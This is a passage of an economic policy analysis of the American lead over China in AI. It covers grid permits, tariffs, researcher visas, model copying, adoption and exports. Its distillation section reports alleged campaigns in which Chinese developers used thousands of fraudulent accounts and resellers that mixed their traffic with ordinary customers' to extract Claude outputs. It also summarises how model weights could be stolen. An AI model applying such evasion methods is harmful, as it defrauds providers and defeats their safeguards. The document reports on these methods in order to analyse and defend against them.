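Faster permits can change a country's competitive position, because no company can buy its way out of a queue. Anthropic blames years of delay on "lengthy, patchwork regulatory processes", and New Mexico fits that description. But most of the obstacles there came from state offices, so a federal order would have removed only some of them. Changes to the grid queue could help more sites. Texas, which has the fastest queue in the country, lets new power plants connect before the utility finishes its upgrades, provided they can be turned off when the lines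 are full. It also began charging large customers at least $100,000 for a study and asking for proof that they control their site, after which speculative requests slowed. Works in Progress goes further and proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, so that the most valuable projects connect first.

**Federal land** for data centres adds little because developers and landowners have already announced far more sites than anyone can power. A federal site may avoid a zoning dispute or a refusal like the New Mexico land office's, but it still needs a pipeline or a power line.

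**Loan guarantees** matter least to the companies that build most of the compute, because they can borrow easily. If the government guaranteed $10 billion of loans and every dollar paid for compute that nobody would otherwise have built, the addition would equal 1.5% of the $670 billion, or about three days of growth. Guarantees are more likely to make a difference for transformer factories and power lines, whose owners need decades of customers and cannot be sure that the AI boom will last that long.

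**Support for new wind and solar generation** is being cut. The Inflation Reduction Act gave qualifying wind and solar farms a tax credit of about $30 per megawatt-hour. A law of July 2025 ends it for farms that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt had told Congress that the country needed energy "in all forms" to beat China. Ending the credit will matter less where the main obstacle is the wait for a grid connection. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited five years or more. Works in Progress reports that connecting 30% of them would have cut the cost of PJM's 2025 capacity auction by 63%. Where projects can connect quickly, as in Texas, ending the credit is more likely to reduce the number of power plants built.

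**Moratoria** stop construction outright. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one, halting new data centres that need more than 50 MW for up to a year (ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026); Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026)). It halted $10 billion of development (Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026)). That is 1.5% of a year's spending by the largest companies, and some of it will move to other states. Earlier attempts at moratoria mattered even less. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, when the state had under 5 MW planned, and the four Indiana counties that Knuhtsen and colleagues list had no data centres to stop.

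This could change if the opposition reaches the states where companies are building. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the November midterm elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Much of that capacity is speculative, but unlike Maine, these are states where companies are building. Residents have reasons to object, since the cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year and households pay part of that. New York's package would make developers contribute to grid upgrades, which might do more for the build-out than overriding local objections.

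### Tariffs on chips and grid equipment

Until new American factories open, the tariffs meant to attract them raise the price of what the country's data centres have to import. The tariff most directly related to AI, a 25% duty imposed in January 2026 on certain advanced chips, applies to the H200s that Nvidia sends on to China. It exempts chips for American data centres, so it spares most of the build-out. Grid equipment is more exposed. In June 2025 President Trump doubled the tariffs on steel and aluminium, which go into transformers and power lines, to 50%. The administration has changed rates and exemptions often since then, so working out what a given rate would do is more useful than listing the current ones.

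Suppose that servers, including their chips, make up 60% of the cost of a data centre and electrical equipment makes up 10%. A 25% tariff on all servers would then raise the total cost by 15%. If compute grows fivefold a year, this would delay its growth by ln(1.15)/ln(5) years, or 32 days. A budget of $670 billion would buy about $87 billion less equipment. If the exemption covers nine-tenths of the servers, the delay falls to about three days. A 50% tariff on electrical equipment alone would raise the total cost by 5%, a delay of 11 days.

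The formula understates the harm from the tariff on electrical equipment, because an entire site can wait for one part if a supplier responds by selling its transformers in Europe instead. Supporters of such a tariff can answer that the country should not depend on a rival for its grid. Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University told Tian and Wen that the United States does not make enough transformers and imports many, some from China. But a tariff gives manufacturers little extra reason to expand when they already have more customers than they can serve. A guaranteed order for ten years would give them a stronger reason.

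### The build-out and the five questions

Grid connections and transformers are scarce, and permits sometimes are, but land is not, and the largest companies are not short of money. Faster connections therefore ease a shortage, while federal land and most loan guarantees do not. Apart from the duty on H200s bound for China, these measures affect only the United States. Chinese developers do not wait in American queues or pay the tariffs on goods imported for American data centres, so those costs and delays reduce the American lead in compute with no offsetting effect on China.

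| Change | Effect on American compute |
|---|---|
| Every new site opens three months earlier, with chips ready to install | 3 months ahead |
| Every new site opens three months earlier, with no spare chips | almost none |
| $10 billion of guaranteed loans, all for extra compute | 3 days ahead |
| Moratoria remove a tenth of the compute due in a year | 24 days behind |
| 25% tariff on all servers | 32 days behind |
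| 25% tariff on servers, nine-tenths of them exempt | 3 days behind |

These figures are upper limits for the effect on the best models, which tends to be less than half as large. The first two rows differ only in chip supply, so the value of faster permits depends on when chips stop being the main constraint. If Ontiveros and colleagues are right about the grid, that value will rise from 2027.

A new power line or a better queue for grid connections lasts for decades, and China cannot cancel the benefit by copying it because it already has the electricity. China could retaliate by restricting transformer exports, much as the United States restricts chip exports. Private companies were already spending $670 billion a year, so a minister can claim very little credit for opening a data centre on federal land. Permits make more of a difference, since Oracle had the money and had agreed to change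 its power source but still could not get a pipeline.

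## Researchers, visas and public research money

Chips and electricity determine how much computing a country can do. The quality of the models it builds with that computing depends on its researchers, and governments affect their supply mainly through visas and grants. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from China, so American immigration rules can move talent from one rival to the other.

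### Why a few hundred people matter

Much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which researchers have to find. A company can use a better algorithm on every chip it owns. If one researcher finds a way to train the same model with 10% less compute, a developer that spends $6 billion on compute saves $600 million.

The groups that do this work are small. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, updated its study of the people behind DeepSeek's seven main papers. It counted 356 authors, up from 223 a year earlier, but only 31 appear on all seven. Ten of those 31 have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

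### Where researchers study and where they stay

China now produces more AI papers than the United States. At a leading international conference in 2026, institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong produced more than half of the papers and American institutions about 32%, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Tsinghua University had 332 papers. Paper counts exaggerate China's position at the frontier, because the leading American companies keep many of their best methods secret, but they are a fair guide to where students are learning to do research.

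Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace, more than half (145) had never worked or studied at a foreign institution. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Only 13 had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them also went back to China. The 80 with any American affiliation had the highest average citation count, at 4,108.

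The institution also reports that the median author's citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year. The increase is weaker evidence of talent than it looks, because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers.

However, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that most had. It followed up a sample of 675 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the field's most selective conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

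These results are compatible because the two studies started with different groups of people. The Hoover Institution started with people who had written DeepSeek's papers, so it was bound to find many who had returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already in the United States, so their study is the better guide to how many leave. Their sample of 100 people is small, though, and the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Their finding fits CSET's earlier *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, which reports that nine in ten of the Chinese citizens who completed American doctorates in AI through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

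The United States has had more trouble attracting new researchers than keeping the ones it has. The 2019 sample came from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, which repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022:

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
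| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half |

In 2019, 56% of the authors with Chinese first degrees were in the United States and 37% were in China. By 2025 the share who remained in China had more than doubled, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. If it started from the same 37%, about three-quarters or more stayed in 2025.

Sheehan and Zhuang list reasons in both the United States and China why Chinese researchers stay home. Since 2018, Chinese applicants have faced visa delays and talk of a ban on Chinese students, and in a 2021 survey 42% of Chinese university researchers in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them. Meanwhile, Chinese companies now offer frontier work, which few did ten years ago. Nobody has separated the two effects, so easier visas might attract only some of the people who now stay home.

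### The $100,000 fee

The H-1B is the main American work visa for skilled professionals. Companies compete in a lottery for 85,000 visas a year, but universities are exempt from the limit. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay a $100,000 fee for each new petition for someone living abroad. The fee did not apply to people already in the country, including foreign graduates of American universities, as Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) explains.

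Courts have disagreed about whether the president can charge the H-1B fee. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it in December 2025. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, calling the fee an unauthorised tax, according to a summary by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. On 24 July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the appeal is pending. Trump still extended it in September, until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The law firm Fredrikson does not expect the appeals court's final decision until 2027.

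The fee was in force during the spring 2026 lottery, and registrations fell 38.5%, from 343,981 to 211,600, the Miami Herald reports. Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) reports that employers had recently hired about four in ten of their new H-1B workers from abroad. Four-tenths of 343,981 is about 138,000, close to the drop of 132,000, so the figures are consistent with the fee stopping nearly all company hiring from abroad. But the fee does not explain the whole drop. WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* shows that eligible registrations had already fallen from 759,000 to 344,000 in the two years before the fee, largely because officials removed the advantage employers gained by entering the same person several times. Immigration advisers told Bloomberg Law that technology companies were also hiring fewer,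 more senior people as they spent more on AI.

Companies still entered about two and a half people for every available H-1B visa, so the fall in registrations did not mean fewer H-1B workers. But the mix of people selected changed. A new rule gives the best-paid jobs four lottery entries and the worst-paid jobs one. According to NDTV's *Days Of Abusing H-1B Visas Are Over*, 71.5% of those selected held an American master's degree or higher, up from 57%. Selection rates at several large immigration firms rose from about one in three to well over half. A frontier AI company hiring a new Stanford PhD on a high salary therefore probably had a better chance of getting a visa than before.

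Universities fared much worse. Bloomberg Law reports that the fee blocked almost all their recruitment from abroad through the programme. The $100,000 fee is more than most postdoctoral researchers earn in a year, and few grants would cover it. The effect on AI will appear slowly, as departments go without people who would have taught and supervised students.

The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a replacement, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which would charge companies $103,265 for every petition under the annual limit, including those for graduates of American universities. It would exempt universities, renewals and workers changing employer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *US Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision*. A thousand such hires would cost a large AI company $103 million, about 0.015% of what the biggest technology companies will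 spend on computing clusters this year. A start-up with ten employees would find the fee much harder to pay.

### Students and green cards

Foreign graduates usually start their American careers on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work for a year after a degree, or three years in science and engineering. The administration has considered charging $100,000 for it too, Barnes & Thornburg reports, and a headline in INDIA New England News' *US Ends Automatic Work Permit Extensions* (2026) puts a proposed fee at $70,000. Such a fee could do more harm to AI research than the one on H-1B visas, because graduates would face it while deciding whether to stay, before they have an employer committed enough to pay it. It could also discourage students from coming, since many choose an American university partly for the chance to work afterwards.

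Permanent residence has become less predictable as well:

- In May 2026 the immigration agency USCIS said that temporary residents who wanted a green card must apply from their home country "except in extraordinary circumstances", according to USCIS's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Will Grant ‘Adjustment of Status’* (2026). A week later officials said this was not a major change and left the decision to individual officers, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS directs green card applicants to undergo adjustment of status* records.
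- In August the State Department paused immigrant visas worldwide while it retrained consular staff, as Michelle (2026), in *U.S. Pauses Immigrant Visa Processing Worldwide*, reported.
- In October the Labor Department froze a required step in green-card applications from seven companies, including Microsoft and Adobe, over alleged fraud. The administration also opened investigations into nine universities, according to The Korea Times' *US freezes green card applications from Microsoft, major IT firms* (2026).
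- The same month, the government ended automatic extensions of work permits. Some green-card applicants and some spouses of H-1B workers may now have to stop work while they wait for a renewal.

No one has yet measured how these changes affected AI hiring. They matter for the US lead because they affect people already working in American laboratories, the group the United States has been best at keeping. A researcher with a competing offer from Beijing or London may not wait to see how an officer uses discretion. Sheehan and Zhuang collected their data in 2025, so their 87% figure doesn't show how researchers will react to the 2026 measures.

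### Public research money

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computer science research at American universities. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead gave it about $8.75 billion. The request may still have led departments to admit fewer doctoral students, because they did not know whether their grants would continue.

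Since 2024 the NSF has also run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics time on computers that agencies and companies provide. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years, or about $430 million a year. The biggest technology companies spend more than that on clusters in six hours. At the price of the first cluster at Colossus 2, $1 billion buys about 29,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of what Huawei has at Horinger. Public money on this scale cannot help universities build frontier models, but it can let students learn on the hardware that companies use and let people outside those companies study how models behave.

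A new grant would affect the lead mainly through the people it trains. A professor who wins one this year admits a student next year, and that student finishes a doctorate five or six years later and then joins a company. The discoveries they make help both the United States and China, because universities publish them and Chinese developers read the papers. A cut in grants might even help American companies at first, if professors and students left universities to join them, but the companies would later have fewer graduates to hire.

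### The case for tighter rules

Some people trained at American universities now work for Chinese competitors. The Washington Times (2025) lists leaders of Chinese AI institutions who once worked for Microsoft or Facebook or studied at Carnegie Mellon University. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to found Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. Even without espionage, the knowledge people take with them can help a rival as much as stolen files. Espionage is a real risk too, though Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed.

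Dealing with either problem by keeping Chinese researchers out would do the United States a lot of harm. For every person in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, almost nine stayed in the United States. An entry ban makes sense only if the average returnee helps China far more than the average stayer helps the United States. That could be true of Yang, but it is hard to believe of all ten returnees. Most of the researchers a ban excluded would also work in China instead. Screening people who handle model weights and unpublished methods would do the United States much less harm.

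Supporters of the fee also want to protect American workers. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a White House claim that registrations by large outsourcing companies fell by 92%. If those companies were hiring low-paid staff for routine software work, the United States loses little of its AI lead without them. The wage-weighted lottery provides most of the protection supporters want without charging employers to hire scarce researchers. Falling computer science enrolment at American universities complicates the case for protection, because having fewer American graduates will make foreign ones more valuable in a few years, unless students are right that AI will leave fewer jobs for either group.

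AI may make researchers less scarce. If models come to do most AI research, progress will depend more on how many copies a country can run, and the American advantage in compute will matter more than immigration. Until then, each researcher who directs many AI agents gets more done, so losing one does more harm. Someone who expects AI to automate research within two years should therefore care a great deal about green cards for the people already in the laboratories and hardly at all about student visas.

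### How long a loss of researchers takes to matter

Top researchers are scarce, and US immigration rules affect China as well as the United States, because many researchers who do not come to the United States work in China instead. Effective compute grows by a factor of about 17.5 a year, of which better algorithms contribute a factor of 3.5. If losing researchers slows algorithmic progress by a share f, a developer falls behind by f × ln(3.5)/ln(17.5) years for each year the slowdown lasts. A 10% slowdown puts it 16 days behind per year.

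Suppose the United States stopped admitting researchers from China altogether. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If newcomers make up a tenth of the workforce each year, 38% of them are Chinese and nobody replaces them, the losses build up like this:

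| Years since the ban | Share of researchers lost | Total delay to American developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3 to 6 days |
| 3 | 11% | 19 to 36 days |
| 5 | 19% | 7 to 13 weeks |
| 10 | 38% | 6 to 11 months |

The higher figures assume that research speed rises in proportion to the number of researchers. The lower ones assume that it rises with the square root of that number, because people in larger groups duplicate each other's work. Both leave out the work excluded researchers would do for Chinese companies, which would shorten the lead further. They also leave out that Chinese developers copy American methods and would have fewer to copy, which would protect some of the lead.

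A complete ban would set the United States back about a month over three years, but by as much as its whole present lead over ten. The actual measures are much milder. If the $100,000 fee kept away a quarter of one year's arrivals from China, it would set American developers back one or two days for each year those people stayed away. A fee on OPT could have a larger effect because it would apply to every new class of graduates.

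The gains and losses from these policies last for decades, since a researcher who settles in a country at 28 may work there until 65. China has competed for the same people with better jobs. Governments can take credit only for researchers and research they would not have had without the policy. A visa for a Chinese student with an offer from Tsinghua therefore counts for a lot, while a grant for a project that a company would have paid for counts for almost nothing.

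## After a model is built: copying, adoption and sales abroad

Chips, electricity and researchers help a country build better models than its rivals. But the country may gain little from those models if rivals copy them within months, few of its own firms use them, or foreign customers prefer cheaper ones.

### Five ways to copy a model

| Route | What the follower gets | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
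| Published research | The method, but no trained model | Companies publish less |
| Staff who change employer | Knowledge of what worked and what failed | Better pay and visas, confidentiality rules |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability | Account checks, hidden reasoning, sanctions |
| Open-weight release | The whole model, usually legally | Limits on release |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, even an unreleased one | Computer security, staff vetting |

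Methods spread even when their inventors publish little. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Followers avoid paying for the experiments that failed, but they start late. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

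Governments can do little to stop AI methods from spreading through publications and staff moves. The leading American companies already keep their best methods secret, so a ban on publishing would mainly hurt universities. Staff moves probably help the United States more than China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

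### Distillation

American companies routinely distil their own models, training smaller and cheaper versions on the largest models' answers. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distil American models through false accounts, in breach of the terms of use.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was doing this, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

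Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over six weeks between April and June, to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from Eric Schmidt's think tank SCSP, collects these figures and cautions that they are a company's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

The American government went further in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of its details are hard to accept. Its list of the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, eight months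 after R1.

The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because K3 came out about five weeks later, which left too little time. The public evidence supports Lambert on this point, though the agencies may have evidence they cannot publish.

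Lambert also explains why distillation may matter less than it did. Developers use the copied answers mainly early in fine-tuning, with perhaps a million examples, to show a model how to approach a new kind of problem. Most of the work comes afterwards, when the model practises on tasks and learns from its successes and failures. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and developers can also distil from open-weight models, to which nobody can cut off access. The blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls distillation a useful start but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

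Epoch AI estimates a larger effect from distillation. It says that about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If effective compute grows 17.5 times a year, a threefold saving equals about four and a half months of growth. But Chinese models are only about three months closer to American ones than the compute formula predicts, and other causes account for some of that difference. Distillation therefore probably shortens the American lead by less than three months.

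Another reason for doubt is that the American lead grew while, by the agencies' account, Chinese companies were already distilling on a large scale. SCSP's chart of the two countries' best models shows a lead of about three points on Epoch AI's index in January 2025 and about nine by November.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers and share intelligence. Altered answers would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that in April the White House promised in a memo to help companies identify copying campaigns. A House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

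These measures will work better against bulk requests than against people who sell their own conversations with a model, a route that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls elusive. China has threatened countermeasures. The Interconnected blog post *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation will be "a temporary setback for some labs", mostly the independent ones, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

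### Open-weight models

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The lag in hacking is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

American limits on open-weight releases would not widen the lead much, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index by late April, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. Chinese developers would lose little if American companies stopped releasing weights, and foreign customers who want to run a model themselves would have fewer American ones to choose from. The better argument for limits is safety, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its weights are released.

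### What it would cost to protect the weights

Theft is the only route that could give a rival the best model before its owner releases it. The known cases are less serious. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres, which would help a rival build computers but contained no frontier model. A spy agency that stole a model would not announce it, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that no frontier model has been stolen.

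Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into data centres. They defined five levels of security, ranging from one that stops amateurs to one that should stop most operations by the best spy agencies. They thought companies would need years and help from the national security services to reach the highest level. Their recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them.

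The direct cost of security matters less than the inconvenience to researchers. If security added 3% to the cost of training, it would delay a developer once, by about a week. If it also made researchers 5% slower, because they had to work on isolated computers or ask permission to open files, it would delay the developer by another 18 days every year.

Stealing the best American model would erase a lead of about seven months, at least until the next model came out. The precautions reduce that lead by 18 days a year, so they are worthwhile if they lower the yearly chance of such a theft by at least nine percentage points. They would need to lower it by more if the lead soon reopened, and by less if the thief could use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

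### Ding's argument about diffusion

If rivals can copy a model within months, a country's gains depend heavily on how well it uses the model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues more broadly in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies than from inventing them or dominating the industries that make them.

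One of his cases is the United States overtaking Britain before the First World War. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, American output per person rose from about three-quarters of Britain's in 1870 to slightly more than Britain's in 1913. Germany's was still only about three-quarters of Britain's in 1913, even though it had the world's best chemists and its companies made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. This suggests that leading in new industries does not decide such contests.

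Ding attributes this to machine tools. American factories learned to make identical parts with specialised machines, and the method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and manufacturers agreed on standard screw threads so that one firm's parts would fit another's machines. Although Germany had better scientists, the United States had more people who could set up a production line.

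Ding applies the same reasoning to AI. He has found that China does much better on measures of invention than on measures of how widely its firms use new technology. He recommends that the United States train many AI engineers rather than concentrate on breakthroughs.

His theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and other factors could explain each of them. The United States also had cheap coal and iron ore, millions of immigrants and a huge home market without internal tariffs. It would probably have overtaken Britain with worse engineering colleges, though perhaps later.

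Timing is a bigger problem, because new technology can take decades to spread. Factories took about 40 years after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors. If AI automates AI research within a few years, such slow adoption would matter little, because an AI company could use its own model to build the next one without any hospital or bank adopting it. Some military uses don't need wide adoption either, since a few specialists with the best hacking model could do a great deal of damage.

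Ding's argument is therefore strongest if AI turns out to be an ordinary rivalry, and weakest for hacking and automated research. Even in the ordinary case, a better model helps somewhat, since firms are more likely to adopt AI that works. But a seven-month lead makes little difference to a hospital system that takes five years to change how it works.

### China's AI+ Initiative

China's government has adopted something close to Ding's view. In August 2025 the State Council published guidelines for the AI+ Initiative, which cover science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. They call for the "penetration" of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for a fully intelligent economy and society by 2035. The guidelines do not define penetration, so officials have a lot of freedom to declare success. State-owned companies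 are supposed to try AI in their operations, and many cities give small firms vouchers for computing time.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a theory that countries win AI leadership through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than one breakthrough model. The paper leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because of a shortage of chips.

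A RAND study reprinted in Zhou (2026), *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, found that American AI developers were more often in software, health care, science and cybersecurity, and Chinese ones in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy. About a fifth of AI firms in each country build general models.

### Who uses AI more

The most direct comparison comes from Microsoft, which uses data from more than a billion Windows devices to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI. Its estimates for an early period, apparently the first half of 2025, were 26.3% for the United States and 15.4% for China, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the American figure had reached 31.3% by the first quarter of 2026, but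 that the country ranked only 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%.

Microsoft's estimate that 15.4% of working-age adults in China use generative AI is probably too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the company's data are limited in parts of the country. China has roughly 970 million people in that age group, so the estimate implies about 150 million users. But ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone had about 380 million monthly users in 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile that 张 quotes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Some of the difference is growth between the two dates, but an estimate that relies on Windows computers will tend to undercount users in a country where people mostly use phones.

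Figures for business adoption are even harder to compare. *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that 81% of the Chinese companies KPMG surveyed used AI agents in their IT departments, compared with 69% worldwide. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the US businesses in the payments company Ramp's sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. KPMG asked companies what they had deployed, while Ramp looked at what its customers bought, which misses free tools.

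Neither figure measures whether AI made anyone more productive. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports that almost half of 205 Chinese executives surveyed said the returns on AI were below expectations. These sources give little reason to think that the American lead in using AI is as wide as the lead in compute, though they do not show that China has overtaken the United States in use.

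### Policies that affect adoption

Governments can raise adoption most where they already pay for the service or write the rules, as in health care. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* (Wu et al., 2023) found that American insurers had billing codes for only 16 AI procedures, although the regulator had authorised more than 500 devices. A hospital has little reason to buy a tool that nobody pays it to use, so a new billing code may raise adoption more than a research grant would.

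If the American government approved AI software in three months instead of 12 to 18, its employees could use much newer models, and suppliers could more easily persuade other cautious customers. Training matters because most firms need people who can fit a model to their records and procedures, and small firms rarely have them. These people are the modern equivalent of Ding's mechanical engineers. Companies also blame differing state laws for slow adoption, which is part of the dispute over preemption.

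Public trust affects how all these measures work. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of American respondents. Respondents in China may be less willing to criticise government policy, but the difference is too large to dismiss. If American patients and workers expect AI to harm them, a rule that makes companies test products and compensate people for mistakes could speed up adoption, even though it raises the companies' costs.

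### The American plan to export AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign customers, including chips, servers, data systems, models, security and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Selected groups can get federal loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help. The program follows David Sacks's view that the world should run on American technology, but the November rule on chips for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil makes some of those sales harder.

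Cheap Chinese open-weight models are the main competition in software. In June 2026, developers on OpenRouter sent about 18 trillion tokens a week through Chinese models and about 5.5 trillion through American ones, according to OpenRouter. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and Epoch AI warns that such rankings are misleading because most Claude users do not go through the service.

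Revenue gives a very different result. 张 breaks down Epoch AI's estimate that six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures are annualised revenue for September 2026:

| Company | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |

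The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that Rhodium Group reached a similar total of $10.7 billion for seven companies.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion a year later. Their total must have passed $11 billion around May 2025, so the Chinese companies were about 16 months behind in revenue, more than twice their average lag in models.

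Open weights help explain why such widely used models earn their developers so little. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai put its GLM 5.3 Flash model on OpenRouter at half price and released the weights. Twelve other companies were selling access to it a day later, and 26 were by 15 September. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, and its daily volume fell by 70% even though total use of the model grew by 17%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Moonshot has tried to avoid this with a licence that requires large hosting companies to sign a commercial agreement, and it reportedly wants up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3.

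The Chinese state makes up some of the shortfall. Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes government support for open-weight models as substantial but not guaranteed to continue. China may also gain influence without revenue. If companies abroad build products on Chinese models, Chinese developers set those companies' technical habits and the political limits on what the models will discuss. But a foreign company that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Beijing does, whereas it could lose access to a closed American model.

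### Security, adoption and exports under the five questions

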